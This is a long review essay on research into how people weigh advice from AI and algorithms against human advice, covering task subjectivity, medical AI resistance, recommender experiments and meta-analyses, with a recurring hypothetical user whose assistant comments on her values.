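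This shows that people let a language model influence a decision much like one they face in real life. Nobody received human advice, so it doesn't show that they prefer a machine to a person. The weight of 0.41 is somewhat above the 0.30–0.35 that earlier studies usually found for advice from other people, but those studies used other tasks, and a Korean pension adviser might have had as much influence or more.

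People's opinion of their own work mattered here too. After deciding, 27% believed that their original portfolio had offered both a higher return and a lower risk than the recommended one, but this was true for only 3%. Those who wrongly believed it moved about 14% of the way to the recommended portfolio, compared with 26% for everyone else. Some of them may have formed this belief after deciding, to justify ignoring the advice.

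### Labels on advice from language models

When advice is only a number, people have little to judge it by except its source. Language models also give arguments, which people can assess for themselves, and this may be why labels naming the source seem to matter less in newer experiments. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), messages about public policies shifted people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average. The shift did not differ significantly between messages labeled as written by an AI and those labeled as written by a human, although 94.6% of the people who saw a label believed it.

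*Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports the same result for conversations. In an experiment with 955 people, Boissin, Costello and Alonso had a language model argue against conspiracy theories and other unfounded beliefs that participants held. The model was about equally persuasive whether the researchers introduced it as an AI tool or as a human expert. Neither this experiment nor the previous one showed signs of aversion or appreciation, though both concerned claims about the outside world and neither measured how much weight people gave to advice.

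*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) used a forecasting game to measure how much weight 69 students gave to advice. The students received preset numbers labeled as coming from a city's AI system, a personal AI assistant or a human expert. One method of calculation gave weights of 0.65 for the city's system and 0.55 for each of the other two, which suggests a preference for the city's system. This method counts rounds more heavily when the advice is far from the student's initial forecast. A simple average across participants ranked the human expert highest at 0.44, followed by the personal assistant at 0.41 and the city's system at 0.38. Neither ranking is good evidence that the labels affected the weight students gave the advice, because the sample was small, the sources always appeared in the same order, and each source was used for a different task.

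People prefer some human advisers to machines. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, used moral dilemmas that readers had sent to a New York Times columnist, a professor of philosophy and law. Before seeing any advice, 72.6% of participants said they would rather hear from a human expert than from an AI such as ChatGPT. Among those who read both the columnist's advice and GPT-4's, 53.2% preferred the columnist's when they knew who had written it, and 46.3% when they did not. Knowing the source therefore slightly reduced the preference for the machine's advice. Logg and colleagues found the reverse, but their human advisers were ordinary participants rather than professionals like the columnist.

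*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test to a personal decision. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and said how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity. Some first discussed the choice with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant and some with nobody. They rated the AI as far more trustworthy than the human adviser (d = 0.92), but average donations were £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and chance could explain the differences.

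The advisers were real, so the two conditions differed in more than the label. ChatGPT wrote about 525 words per conversation and the humans about 65. When advisers suggested an amount, the average was almost the same for both (£36.70 and £35.90), so similar donations don't prove that people gave the two sources equal weight. Only 64% of participants advised by a person believed the adviser was human, despite the label. Jones and colleagues similarly found that 53% of people who had talked to a human adviser thought it was an AI.

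### Ruth as the assistant's rival

Ruth scored time with her children at 40, and the assistant scored it at 70. If she gave the assistant's description a weight of 0.38, like the participants in the attraction task, she would raise her score to about 51. If she thought a group of people had read her chats and reached the same conclusion, a weight of 0.26 would raise it to about 48.

But those participants were judging strangers. Ruth is judging a description of herself, and she can draw on decades of experience that she never mentioned in the chats. The view therefore predicts that she will take the description more seriously from the assistant than from an acquaintance who has read the same messages, but will give her own opinion more weight than either. If she considers herself the expert on her own values, she may discount both advisers so heavily, as the security professionals did, that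 the machine's advantage nearly disappears.

Ruth's confidence should matter as well. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch, 2025) reports a study in which 200 people planned events such as a dinner party and could ask for advice written by GPT-4. Those who were less confident in their own planning, or more confident in the AI, were more likely to ask for it. The assistant will probably influence Ruth more if she has been going back and forth about the promotion for weeks than if she decided the day the offer came.

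## The view that resistance depends on how personal or subjective the task seems

A third view of the evidence is that people's acceptance of a machine depends on whether they think it suits the task. They accept one for work that looks like measurement, such as forecasting sales, and resist one when the answer seems to depend on taste, feeling, or what makes one person different from another. In the attraction experiment by Logg and colleagues, the people who trusted an algorithm about romance were predicting a stranger's feelings. On this view, that detail is decisive.

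This pattern may arise because people believe that machines can't deal with subjective matters, or because they believe that machines overlook whatever is particular to the individual, which psychologists call uniqueness neglect. A joke recommendation could trigger both beliefs. But a task can be personal without being a matter of taste, like diagnosing skin cancer, or the reverse, like predicting next month's hit song.

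### Advertisements for dating and financial advice

In *Let the Machine Decide*, Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019) call a task objective if it involves measurable facts, and subjective if it is open to interpretation and rests on opinion or intuition. People in their studies saw data analysis and giving directions as very objective, and thought algorithms did them better than human experts. They thought the opposite about hiring employees and recommending romantic partners.

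To see whether such opinions affect behaviour, the researchers ran four advertisements on Facebook. Each offered either dating advice or financial advice, from either a human or an algorithm. The share of people who clicked was:

| | Human adviser | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Dating advice | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| Financial advice | 1.8% | 1.6% |

For dating advice, the ad offering a human adviser got about four times as many clicks as the ad offering an algorithm, while for financial advice the two ads got about the same number. Clicks measure behaviour, but they only show interest in a service, because nobody in this experiment received any advice to accept or reject. Facebook's software also helps decide who sees an ad, so the four audiences may have differed in ways the researchers didn't control.

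Castelo and colleagues report over 56,000 participants in two field studies of this kind, and over 1,400 in four online laboratory studies.

The second field study in Boston University's *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (2020) tested whether describing the task differently would make people more willing to use an algorithm. Two advertisements offered dating advice from an algorithm, and one added that studies show objective, quantifiable data to be the best basis for choosing whom to date. More people clicked on that one. In other studies, the same kind of description made people see algorithmic film recommendations as more reliable. The descriptions did not improve the algorithms, so the technique would work just as well for a bad one.

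Dating and finance differ in many ways besides how objective they seem. People may find dating more embarrassing, or may have less experience with software that gives advice about it. Another of the experiments avoids this problem by keeping the task the same. Participants could use an algorithm to help predict the value of a stock index. Some read that share prices depend on numerical indicators, and others read that they depend on feelings and intuition. Reliance on the algorithm was 0.41 when the task sounded objective and 0.22 when it sounded subjective.

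The researchers then told some participants that algorithms can create art and music and understand emotions. The two scores among these participants were 0.40 and 0.36, and the description of the task no longer made a reliable difference. This suggests that people had rejected the algorithm for the "subjective" version because they thought it lacked abilities the task required. Evidence that an algorithm is accurate may not be enough to change their minds, since Castelo and colleagues found that people are less likely to believe such evidence when the task seems subjective.

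Longoni and Cian (2022), in *Artificial intelligence in utilitarian vs. hedonic contexts*, found a similar divide in shopping. People leaned towards an AI recommender when a product's practical qualities mattered most, and towards a human when they were choosing for pleasure. The same coat could lead to either preference, depending on whether the buyer cared about warmth or about how it felt to wear. Longoni and Cian attributed this to a belief that machines are more competent about practical qualities and less competent about pleasure. But when a practical recommendation had to match someone's unique preferences, people again favoured the human. Subjectivity alone does not easily explain this reversal, because the qualities in question were still practical.

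### Uniqueness neglect in medicine

The two beliefs are easier to separate in medicine than in shopping, because whether a tumour is malignant does not depend on anyone's taste. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019) proposed that patients resist medical AI because they expect it to treat every case the same way and so miss what is unusual about theirs. According to NYU Stern's *Patients Are Resistant to Medical AI and Prefer Human Medical Providers*, the term "medical AI" in this work covered any machine that uses an algorithm or statistical model for perceptual, cognitive or conversational functions in patient care.

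The evidence came from 11 surveys with more than 2,500 participants, recruited on university campuses and through Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks. *I, Psychologist*, published by the Association for Psychological Science, reports that people were less likely to schedule a hypothetical diagnostic exam, and less willing to pay for it, if a machine would perform it, even when they had read that the machine was just as accurate. In one study, they would pay more to switch from a machine to a human than to switch the other way.

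Several of the later studies tested whether people resist because they fear that a machine will miss what is special about them. As expected, the people who considered themselves most unusual resisted most. Resistance should also fall when people have less reason for this fear, and it disappeared when the researchers described the automated care as personalised, when the patient was someone else, and when the machine supported a doctor's decision instead of replacing it.

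The result for other patients suggests another reason why people followed an algorithm's advice about Julia's date. People who worry that a machine will miss their own peculiarities may not worry that it will miss Julia's.

How strong the resistance is became a matter of dispute. Three of the surveys asked people to choose between two medical providers on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant no preference. Provider X was always human, while provider Y was either a second human or a machine. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, went back to the average ratings for the machine in the conditions where it had the better record:

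| Service | Machine slightly better | Machine much better |
|---|---|---|
| Screening for skin cancer | 4.64 | 5.97 |
| Triage of a possible emergency | 4.75 | 5.54 |
| Pacemaker implant | 5.25 | 5.48 |

Every average is above 4, so people preferred the machine whenever it was better. Longoni and colleagues had found that people favoured a superior machine over a human less strongly than they favoured a superior human over another human. Pezzo and Beckstead accepted that result but thought it addressed the wrong question. They also calculated that accuracy had two to three times as large an effect as having a machine as one of the options.

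Longoni and colleagues replied in *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision* (2020) that they had never claimed people always reject medical AI. In a compensatory decision, a strength in one respect can make up for a weakness in another. In one of their studies, people chose repeatedly among three providers that differed in type, accuracy (81%, 84% or 87%) and price ($20, $40 or $60). A statistical analysis of the choices found that being a machine counted against a provider, with an average value of −29.78, compared with 26.54 for accuracy and −2.24 for price. They interpreted these figures as showing that provider type mattered most, accuracy nearly as much and price far less.

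People varied greatly, though. The standard deviation for provider type was 52.23, nearly twice the average. If the values followed a bell curve, more than a quarter of participants would have favoured the machine at equal accuracy and price.

"Resistance" here therefore means a penalty that a good enough machine can overcome. Healthcare Purchasing News' *Survey Finds Patients More Likely to Trust Medical AI* (2026) supports this reading. It reports that accuracy outweighed every other feature when American adults considered medical visits that used AI, though a clinician's presence still raised the likelihood of choosing such a visit by 18.4%.

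### Predicting which jokes people will find funny

In medicine, people can at least look up a provider's record, even if they discount it. A human recommender would seem to have a much greater advantage in matters of taste, because a friend knows a person's history and has heard them laugh. Yeomans and colleagues chose jokes as their subject because humans have many advantages there.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein described one of their studies in a column in Valley News (2016), based on an early version of the paper. The researchers recruited 61 pairs of visitors at a museum in Chicago, most of them friends or relatives. The members of each pair sat at separate computers and rated how funny they found the same 12 jokes. They then swapped places. Each saw the other's real ratings of four randomly chosen jokes and predicted the other's ratings of the remaining eight.

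The recommender system also worked from four ratings. It used the ratings of 454 people to estimate how a person's opinion of any four jokes relates to their opinion of the others. In one joke from the research, a customer asks for a new boomerang and for advice on how to throw the old one away. If people who enjoy that joke usually enjoy a certain pun too, a high rating for the boomerang joke raises the predicted rating for the pun.

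People predicted their partners' ratings fairly well, but the system did better. Sunstein reports that it also won several other contests with thousands of people. *It's No Joke*, a post that quotes Forbes on the published paper, gives figures for 75 pairs, including spouses and close friends. Although 71% of the participants had known each other for more than five years, they picked the jokes their partner found funnier only 57% of the time, compared with 61% for the algorithm.

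That lead is small. Someone who asked a friend to choose a hundred times would get about four more wrong choices than someone who asked the software, which hardly matters for jokes. But it is striking that the software did better at all, since it had only a few of the person's ratings to go on. A friend has known the person for years but may know the tastes of only a few dozen people well, and so has little basis for judging which jokes tend to appeal to the same people.

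Yeomans and colleagues found that people were still averse to relying on the recommender, partly because they believed a human's way of choosing was easier to understand. A woman may feel she knows how her brother would pick a joke for her, since he remembers what made her laugh at Christmas. She doesn't have that feeling about a formula that weighs the ratings of 454 strangers, however well it works.

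*Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence* reports five experiments on medical decisions with 2,699 people. Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge concluded that people resist medical AI both because algorithms seem hard to understand and because people overestimate how well they understand a doctor's reasoning. If the same is true when software recommends jokes, explaining the software would help with only part of the problem, since people would still overestimate how well they understood their friends.

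In these contests, people were guessing what someone else would enjoy. People choosing for themselves have better information, and Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) tested how much it helps in *You Know What You Will Like*. From March 2023 to May 2024, the film-rating site MovieLens asked members how they expected to rate films they hadn't seen. In 551 cases, the member rated the film at least a day later. These members' expectations correlated 0.69 with their eventual ratings, compared with 0.34 for the site's own predictions and 0.54 to 0.59 for stronger recommenders that the researchers trained.

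The members' advantage wasn't universal. In putting two of a member's films in the right order, the members were right 72% of the time and the trained recommenders 64% to 67%, a difference that chance could explain. On old films with many ratings, the machines did as well as the members or better. The 551 cases were also a small part of the 26,020 expectations members gave, and people tend to watch films they expect to like.

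Chen and colleagues show why aversion to recommendation software isn't always a mistake. A spouse's guess about whether someone will like a new film is less accurate than the software's, but the person's own expectation is usually more accurate. An experiment that offers only other people's recommendations as the alternative to a machine's can't show how sensible it is for people to trust their own judgment instead.

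### The capability and personalisation framework

Jokes also show that people may not want a machine even when they think it is capable. Qin and colleagues (2025) include this idea in their Capability–Personalization Framework, presented in *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*. The framework predicts that people will appreciate AI if they think that it is more capable than humans at the task and that the task does not need personalisation. If either condition fails, it predicts aversion.

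MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* says people tend to prefer AI for tasks that they think it is good at and that need little personal treatment, such as forecasting a product's sales or estimating which period a painting comes from. People are reluctant to rely on AI to recommend films or diagnose skin cancer because they think those tasks need a personal approach, even though AI can match or beat humans at both. Running an experiment with human participants needs little personal treatment, but people don't yet think AI is good at it.

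The researchers tested the framework with a meta-analysis, which, according to MIT Sloan, combined the results of more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants. Each study compared preferences for AI and for humans in a context such as medical diagnosis or news writing. Coders who had not taken part in the studies rated how capable AI seemed in each context and how much personalisation the context needed.

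The analysis measures preference with the effect size d, the difference between two averages in standard deviations. A positive d means that people preferred AI and a negative one that they preferred humans. If ratings on a seven-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.5, for example, a d of −0.36 means that AI scored about half a point lower. When the researchers divided the contexts at the median rating for capability and for personalisation, they got these averages:

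| Perceived capability of AI | Perceived need for personalisation | Samples | Average d | Range expected for 80% of similar studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | Lower | 52 | 0.20 | −0.26 to 0.66 |
| Higher | Higher | 23 | −0.36 | −0.88 to 0.15 |
| Lower | Higher | 38 | −0.40 | −1.15 to 0.35 |
| Lower | Lower | 37 | −0.70 | −1.87 to 0.46 |

(These rows cover 150 samples with about 38,000 people, fewer than the headline figure.)

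Only the combination of higher capability and lower need for personalisation produces appreciation, as the framework predicts. The pattern also held without eight outliers (averages of 0.27, −0.43, −0.36 and −0.47, in the order of the table) and without the studies that scored below the median for quality (0.23, −0.39, −0.44 and −0.67).

But the framework predicts the result of any single study only loosely. All four ranges in the last column include zero, so a new experiment in any of these categories could easily find the opposite effect. Tests for publication bias, the tendency of journals to favour certain results, were mixed. The signs of possible bias were clearest for tasks where AI seemed less capable and the need for personalisation was higher.

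The averages also suggest that the need for personalisation counts against AI only when people see AI as more capable. In those contexts, d drops from 0.20 to −0.36 as the need rises. Where AI seemed less capable, aversion was if anything weaker for the more personal tasks. Perhaps people who already think a machine is bad at a task don't need another reason to avoid it.

Qin and colleagues also tested whether people resist machines mainly because a task involves emotion, which would predict aversion on emotional tasks even when AI seems capable. Thirteen coders rated how much emotion and how much logical reasoning each of 93 decision contexts involved. For AI that seemed capable, the average d was 0.18 on emotional tasks and 0.07 on less emotional ones, and neither figure differed reliably from zero. People were averse to less capable AI on both kinds of task (−0.50 and −0.53). Sorting tasks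 by how much logic they involved didn't identify where people appreciate AI either.

The meta-analysis counts somewhat against the argument by Castelo and colleagues that people distrust machines on tasks that call for emotion or intuition. It doesn't refute the argument, because a belief that machines lack feeling would show up there as a low rating for capability. But it suggests that the emotional content of a task has no large effect beyond that belief, whereas the need for personalisation does.

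The meta-analysis includes the earlier experiments by Castelo and colleagues, Longoni and colleagues, Longoni and Cian, and Yeomans and colleagues, so it doesn't independently confirm them. Its studies date from 2000 to 2022. Their participants reacted to robots, statistical models, imagined programs and early voice assistants, and hardly any can have had a long conversation with a modern chatbot.

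### Needing personal treatment and getting it

The framework includes a task's need for personalisation as a factor, but has no separate factor for whether the machine provides it. This is a problem for a chatbot with a memory, though not for a painting classifier. For example, people think recommending a film needs a personal approach, and a film service that holds ten years of a viewer's ratings takes one. The framework doesn't clearly predict whether the viewer will prefer the service to a human.

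MIT Sloan phrases the condition as whether the task requires "human sensitivity or a personalized approach", which leaves both answers open. Software can personalise its approach by using someone's history, but if people want human sensitivity, more history won't satisfy them.

The medical surveys support the more optimistic answer. Resistance disappeared when the researchers described automated care as personalised, even though the patients' need for personal treatment had presumably not changed. If people object to being treated like everyone else, a machine that tailors its treatment to each person removes the objection.

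In the joke experiments, by contrast, people were averse to the recommender even though it used their own ratings. One possible reason is that it had only four ratings to use. Another is that people who find a recommender hard to understand may not realise that its choices are tailored to them. When care is described as personalised, people learn this directly, while a film or joke recommendation just appears on the screen.

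A defender of the framework could reply that a system's long history with a user affects its perceived capability but not the need for personalisation. In that case the history would hardly help, because among tasks with a higher need for personalisation, the average d was −0.40 where AI seemed less capable and −0.36 where it seemed more capable. But these averages come from different tasks in different studies, and no participant watched the same system learn about a user.

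Settling this would require an experiment that keeps the task the same and varies how much information the machine has about the participant, preferably using a real system and a human adviser with the same information. The personalised-care survey comes close to this design, but its participants only read a description of care and never saw whether the result fitted them.

People can also disagree about how personal a task is. MIT Sloan gives the example of software that screens job applications. A recruiter may see screening as impersonal sorting that AI does better than people, while an applicant may see it as a very personal judgment and dislike the software. The coders who rated tasks for the meta-analysis were outsiders, so their ratings may be closer to the recruiter's opinion than to the applicant's.

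### Answers from economists and chatbots

An experiment with language models casts some doubt on whether subjective questions still count against machines. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, starts from a model that economists first developed to study gender discrimination. It separates two reasons for marking down a machine's work. An evaluator may believe that machines are less able, or may simply dislike relying on one. In words, the formula is:

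aversion = w × (believed human ability − believed machine ability) + (dislike of using a machine − dislike of using a human)

The weight w, between 0 and 1, measures how much evaluators rely on their general beliefs about the source. It equals τ₁ ÷ (τ₁ + τ₂), where τ₁ is the precision of those beliefs and τ₂ is the precision of what evaluators can tell from the work itself. Precision is 1 divided by the variance, so a vague impression has low precision.

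Suppose someone rates human ability at 6 and machine ability at 4, and has an extra dislike of machines worth 0.5. If the general beliefs and the evidence are equally precise, w is 1/2 and aversion is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 = 1.5. If the work is easy to check, so that the evidence is nine times as precise as the general beliefs, w falls to 1/10 and aversion to 0.7. With perfect evidence, aversion falls to 0.5, which is the extra dislike alone.

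Subjective tasks might produce more aversion to machines even if nobody thinks machines are worse at them than at other tasks. It is harder to see whether an answer to a subjective question is good, so people depend more on what they already think of the source. A dislike of machines, by contrast, would have the same effect on subjective and objective questions.

The experiment took place online in March 2025 with 349 people in the United Kingdom. Each judged whether five answers to economic questions were correct, and earned an extra 50 pence for each correct judgment. One group had objective questions with a clear mathematical answer, while the other had subjective questions about policy or matters that called for judgment under uncertainty. Participants were told that the answers came from academic economists or from AI chatbots, or were told nothing about the source. The answers were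 the same whatever participants were told, and two of the five were wrong.

Antoniou gave each participant a score between −5 and 5 by subtracting the number of answers they called incorrect from the number they called correct. Scores for the economists and the chatbots did not differ significantly on subjective questions (p = 0.418) or on objective ones (p = 0.746). There was also no sign that the economists had a larger advantage on the subjective questions.

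This is weaker evidence against the third view than it may seem, because the "subjective" questions still had a correct answer that at least 70% of academic economists had agreed on, and none of them was about the participant. Questions about tax policy may call for judgment, but a chatbot can answer them without considering what makes a participant unique.

The experiment could also have missed a moderate effect. The groups that judged subjective answers had 67 and 68 people, and a comparison of that size would miss an effect of d = 0.36 nearly half the time. For objective questions, Antoniou showed that any difference was smaller than 1.5 points on the 11-point scale, but a mild preference could fall within that margin, and Antoniou did not run this test for subjective questions.

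### Whether chatbots have weakened the belief

If people rejected machines for subjective tasks because they thought machines lacked human abilities, experience with chatbots should have reduced that resistance. In the stock-index experiment, telling people that algorithms can make art and understand emotion was enough to reduce it. People who have asked a chatbot for a wedding speech, or for advice after a quarrel, have seen something like these abilities first-hand.

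Some newer findings fit this prediction. Antoniou cites a 2024 study by Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen that found little evidence of aversion for either finance or dating, the two subjects of the 2019 advertisements. Digital Health Insights' *MIT study finds patients trust AI medical advice more than doctors* (2025) reports that 300 people rated medical answers from AI as more trustworthy and satisfying than those from doctors, even when the AI was wrong. The participants didn't know the source of the answers, so their ratings show that they liked what the models wrote but can't show whether people have stopped minding where it comes from.

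Other findings suggest that the old belief is still common. In research described by PsyPost's *Job seekers mask their emotions and act more analytical* (2026), applicants played up their analytical side and hid their emotions when they expected an AI to assess them. The researchers attribute this to people seeing machines as processors of facts and numbers, with no intuition or emotional intelligence. PsyPost's *People trust human nurses more than AI* describes an experiment in which human nurses kept an advantage in trust, although whether the advice seemed intuitive mattered more. Before they saw any ethical advice, most participants in the study by Meincke and colleagues said they would rather have it from a human expert.

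Chatbots seem to have weakened people's resistance to what machines say about subjective matters more than they have changed what people expect when a machine is about to judge them. The difference may be whether people have an answer to read. If they do, their general beliefs about machines count for less in Antoniou's model. Job applicants who expect an AI to assess them have only those beliefs to go on. Some people also object to machines on moral grounds, and better answers wouldn't change that.

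### Ruth's assistant and her sister

The assistant's claim that Ruth values time with her children more than the promotion is very personal, so this view predicts that she will take it less seriously from the assistant than from her sister, even if her sister had read the same year of chats. The label experiments suggest the opposite. But Ruth would probably accept the same kind of description from the assistant more readily if it were about a colleague.

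Ruth's resistance should depend partly on how the assistant presents its claim. "Many parents regret taking jobs like this" would sound like advice for anybody. She should resist less if the assistant mentions the school play she missed in March and what she wrote that evening, because this shows that it hasn't treated her like every other parent. These details would also give her some idea of how the assistant reached its conclusion, as she already believes she has with her sister.

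The assistant could also make the claim look like a measurement by telling Ruth that she mentioned missed bedtimes in forty messages and her salary in two. Judging by the reframed dating advertisement, she would then be more willing to believe the claim, even though the evidence would be the same.

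## Whether people act on the distrust they report

Ruth might say that she would rather hear about her values from her sister than from software, and still rethink the promotion because of what the software told her. Some researchers suspect that much of the aversion to machines reported in the literature is like Ruth's, stated but not acted on. When experimenters ask people whose advice they would prefer, most name a human, and the experimenters record this as aversion. The same people might have followed a machine's advice as closely as a human's if they had received it.

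If this is right, it mainly weakens the case that resistance depends on how personal or subjective a task seems, because much of the evidence consists of ratings and imagined choices, such as whether to schedule a hypothetical diagnostic exam. The case that people abandon machines after seeing them make mistakes is less affected, since participants in the 2015 experiments lost real money by betting on the worse forecaster.

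### How large an average of −0.21 is

*Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) pooled 440 effects from two decades of experiments with 76,142 people. On average, people responded slightly less favourably to AI than to humans (average effect size d = −0.21). If one randomly chosen person rated an AI adviser and another rated a human one, the human adviser would get the higher rating about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no preference. This assumes that both sets of ratings follow bell curves of the same width.

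An average like this, with a d of about −0.2, can arise if everyone is slightly reluctant, or if four people in five don't care who advises them and the other one rates the AI a full standard deviation lower. A company that wanted to offer AI advice would have to treat these two groups differently.

The average also combines situations that have little in common. *From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025) pooled 287 effects from 136 studies with over 119,000 people and found a similar average of −0.15. The individual effects ranged from −2.04 to 1.53, with the middle half between about −0.43 and 0.26. In about a quarter of the comparisons, people favoured the AI by more than 0.26, a stronger preference than the average aversion in either meta-analysis. Sampling error accounts for little of this spread. Qin and colleagues found that some of it depends on how capable the AI seems and how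 much personal treatment the task seems to need.

Zehnle and colleagues also found that people responded most negatively when experimenters called the machine a robot or another kind of AI with a body, and less negatively when they called it an AI assistant or just an algorithm. Responses were more negative in transport and public safety than in business and management, where AI improves productivity. An assistant like Ruth's has no body and can't physically injure anyone, so both findings suggest less resistance than the overall average, although neither concerns judgments about a person's values.

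Zehnle and colleagues also found that effects were smaller in experiments with higher ecological validity, meaning those closer to the situations they were meant to represent. Responses also became less negative over the years, particularly people's judgments of AI's competence or performance, and in the most recent years the aversion was close to zero. They conclude that resistance is often an artefact of how researchers study it.

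That conclusion is plausible, but a comparison between studies can't prove it. The experiments with realistic methods may also have tested better machines or easier tasks, which would reduce the aversion even if people always did what they said they would.

### Attitudes, intentions and behaviour

Li and colleagues made the comparison that the claim most needs. They sorted their effects into attitudes, such as beliefs about an AI's ability or comfort with relying on it, and behaviour, which included both intentions to use AI and actual use:

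| Measure | Effects | Average d | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitudes | 127 | −0.12 | −0.21 to −0.03 |
| Behaviour | 160 | −0.17 | −0.28 to −0.07 |

The average for behaviour is slightly further from zero than the average for attitudes, though chance could easily explain the difference. If people didn't act on the distrust they reported, the average for behaviour should be closer to zero. When Li and colleagues adjusted for 21 other features of the studies, acceptance was 0.27 lower in studies of behaviour than in studies of attitudes.

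This counts against the claim, but less than it seems to. Ticking "I would use this service" counts as behaviour here, though it is just a stated intention. Only 7 of the 287 effects came from real settings, and in 215 cases the participants earned nothing extra for doing well. The real-world effects did not differ reliably from the hypothetical ones, but with so few, a large difference could have gone unnoticed.

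Incentives made a larger difference. After the same adjustments, acceptance of AI was 0.36 higher in studies that offered participants an additional incentive. According to this model, a study that measures behaviour and offers an incentive should find acceptance about 0.09 higher than an otherwise identical study that measures attitudes and offers none (−0.27 + 0.36). So what matters may be whether people's answers have consequences for them. But the type of task could also explain the result. Experimenters can pay for accuracy only when a task has a correct answer, so paid tasks are often the measurable kind for which people accept machines anyway, and the model has no separate variable for how subjective a task is.

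Li and colleagues also found that acceptance has increased by about 0.02 a year. At that rate, an average of −0.15 would take seven or eight years to reach zero. Both meta-analyses found that acceptance is rising, though Zehnle and colleagues describe a faster change.

A third meta-analysis found almost the opposite of what the claim predicts. According to the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI*, people generally preferred human advice to AI advice in studies where they had to decide whether to follow it, but had no significant preference in studies where they only evaluated it. For example, they rated AI-generated health plans as highly as human ones, but were more likely to adopt a plan when a human recommended it.

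Here, people approved of the machine's advice but were reluctant to act on it. The two can go together: a woman may think an AI's diet plan is sensible and well written, and still want to see a dietitian before she gives up bread. The preference for humans was weaker when the decision felt distant, for instance because it had little to do with the person making it, whereas a judgment about somebody's own values concerns them directly.

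### Choosing an adviser and using the advice

Pooled studies can't show whether the people who say they distrust machines are the same people who follow machine advice. To test this, an experimenter has to ask participants for their preference and then give them advice. The London psychologists Constanza Musso and Andreas Kappes did this in three experiments with more than 1,250 people, published in *Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin* in late 2026.

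*Ненавидите нейросети?* (Antipov, 2026) describes three experiments in which participants first said whether they would rather get financial advice from a human or from AI. Most chose the human. They then made a provisional decision about several investments, in which they could gain or lose real money. After receiving a recommendation from either a human or an AI, assigned at random, they could change the amount they had invested. In all three experiments, people took the AI's advice into account about as much as the human's.

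In one of Musso and Kappes's experiments, people who trusted AI less had a stronger preference for a human adviser, but they were no less responsive to the AI's recommendations. Musso and Kappes suggest that people can dislike the technology for reasons that barely affect how they judge a particular piece of advice. For example, a man might resent AI for what it is doing to his daughter's job prospects and still be convinced by its argument for buying a bond fund.

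People's actions may seem to conflict with their words partly because the preference they state is weak. Musso (2024), in *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making*, reported a similar result from two investment experiments with 716 people. These may be two of the same three experiments, so they shouldn't count as independent support. Musso's 2023 poster of the same title reports that participants' average preference in the first experiment was 56.78 on a scale from 0 (strongly prefer an AI adviser) to 100 (strongly prefer a human one), where 50 meant indifference.

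Someone at 57 on that scale has very little distrust to act on. The average weight on advice was 0.43, so a participant who planned to invest £40 and received advice to invest £80 would typically have invested about £57. A slight preference for humans probably wouldn't have changed that figure much.

People with strong preferences gave more weight to advice from the source they preferred, whether that was a human or an AI. This result partly contradicts the poster's conclusion that preferences barely matter, and it is hard to reconcile with Antipov's report that low trust in AI made no difference. However, trust and preference are different measures, since a person can trust both advisers, or have little trust in either, and still prefer one.

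Musso also found that people's intention to take advice from a source predicted their behaviour better than their preference between sources did. This makes sense because participants revising an investment had only one recommendation to consider, so they might follow it even if they would have preferred advice from the other source.

Finding no difference between two sources also doesn't prove that they had the same influence. The poster's first experiment had 138 participants and its second had 578. If half of the participants in each had received advice only from the AI and half only from the human, the first would detect a difference of d = −0.21 less than a quarter of the time, and the second about 70% of the time. So the experiments make a large effect of the source unlikely, but they don't rule out an aversion as small as the average in the meta-analyses.

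*AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (2025) found an even wider gap between the adviser people chose and the advice they followed. In three experiments with real incentives, 1,176 participants received investment recommendations from either ChatGPT or a financial professional. They followed ChatGPT's recommendations more often and were more satisfied with them. But when participants in one experiment could choose their adviser, most chose the professional. The paper's explanation is that people are unsure what AI can do until they see what it recommends.

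This agrees with the evidence on labels, in which the source of advice mattered less once people had an argument or answer in front of them. But the recommendations here differed in content as well as source, so people may have followed ChatGPT because its advice was better or clearer. Their preference for ChatGPT's advice also weakened when they could see how their investments were doing, as the view about mistakes would predict. The paper's explanation is that outcomes distracted people from the quality of the recommendations, since a sound investment can lose money for a while.

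Ratings can overstate acceptance too. In the donation experiment by Maier and colleagues, people trusted AI advisers more than human ones and rated them more rational, convincing and sycophantic, but the AI advisers did not have the strong influence these ratings suggest. Trust ratings are therefore an unreliable guide to behaviour in either direction, although the financial experiments show them only understating acceptance.

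### What happens to people who reject the advice

People who act on their distrust by ignoring a machine's advice and keeping their original answer may still be affected by it. *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions* (Salvador, 2026) describes a 440-person experiment that Leily Soleimanof and Derrick Neufeld of Ivey Business School published in August.

Each participant had a short conversation with another player, decided how much money to give them, and predicted how much the other player had given in return. The participant rated their confidence in this prediction and then saw an estimate that supposedly came from AI. The researchers had set this estimate above or below the participant's own, and no algorithm had analysed the conversation. The participant then made a final prediction and rated their confidence again.

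Confidence fell after the advice, most of all among people who rejected it. If a woman predicts that the other player gave her $6, sees an estimate of $3 and stays at $6, her weight on advice is zero, the same as if she had never seen the estimate. But she may be much less sure of her answer than before. People who accept the advice at least have an answer that agrees with the adviser's.

The experiment had no group without advice, so some of the drop could have come from asking the same question twice. The participants were also judging another person's behaviour. Ruth might not become less sure of her own priorities as easily as she would of what a stranger did with some money.

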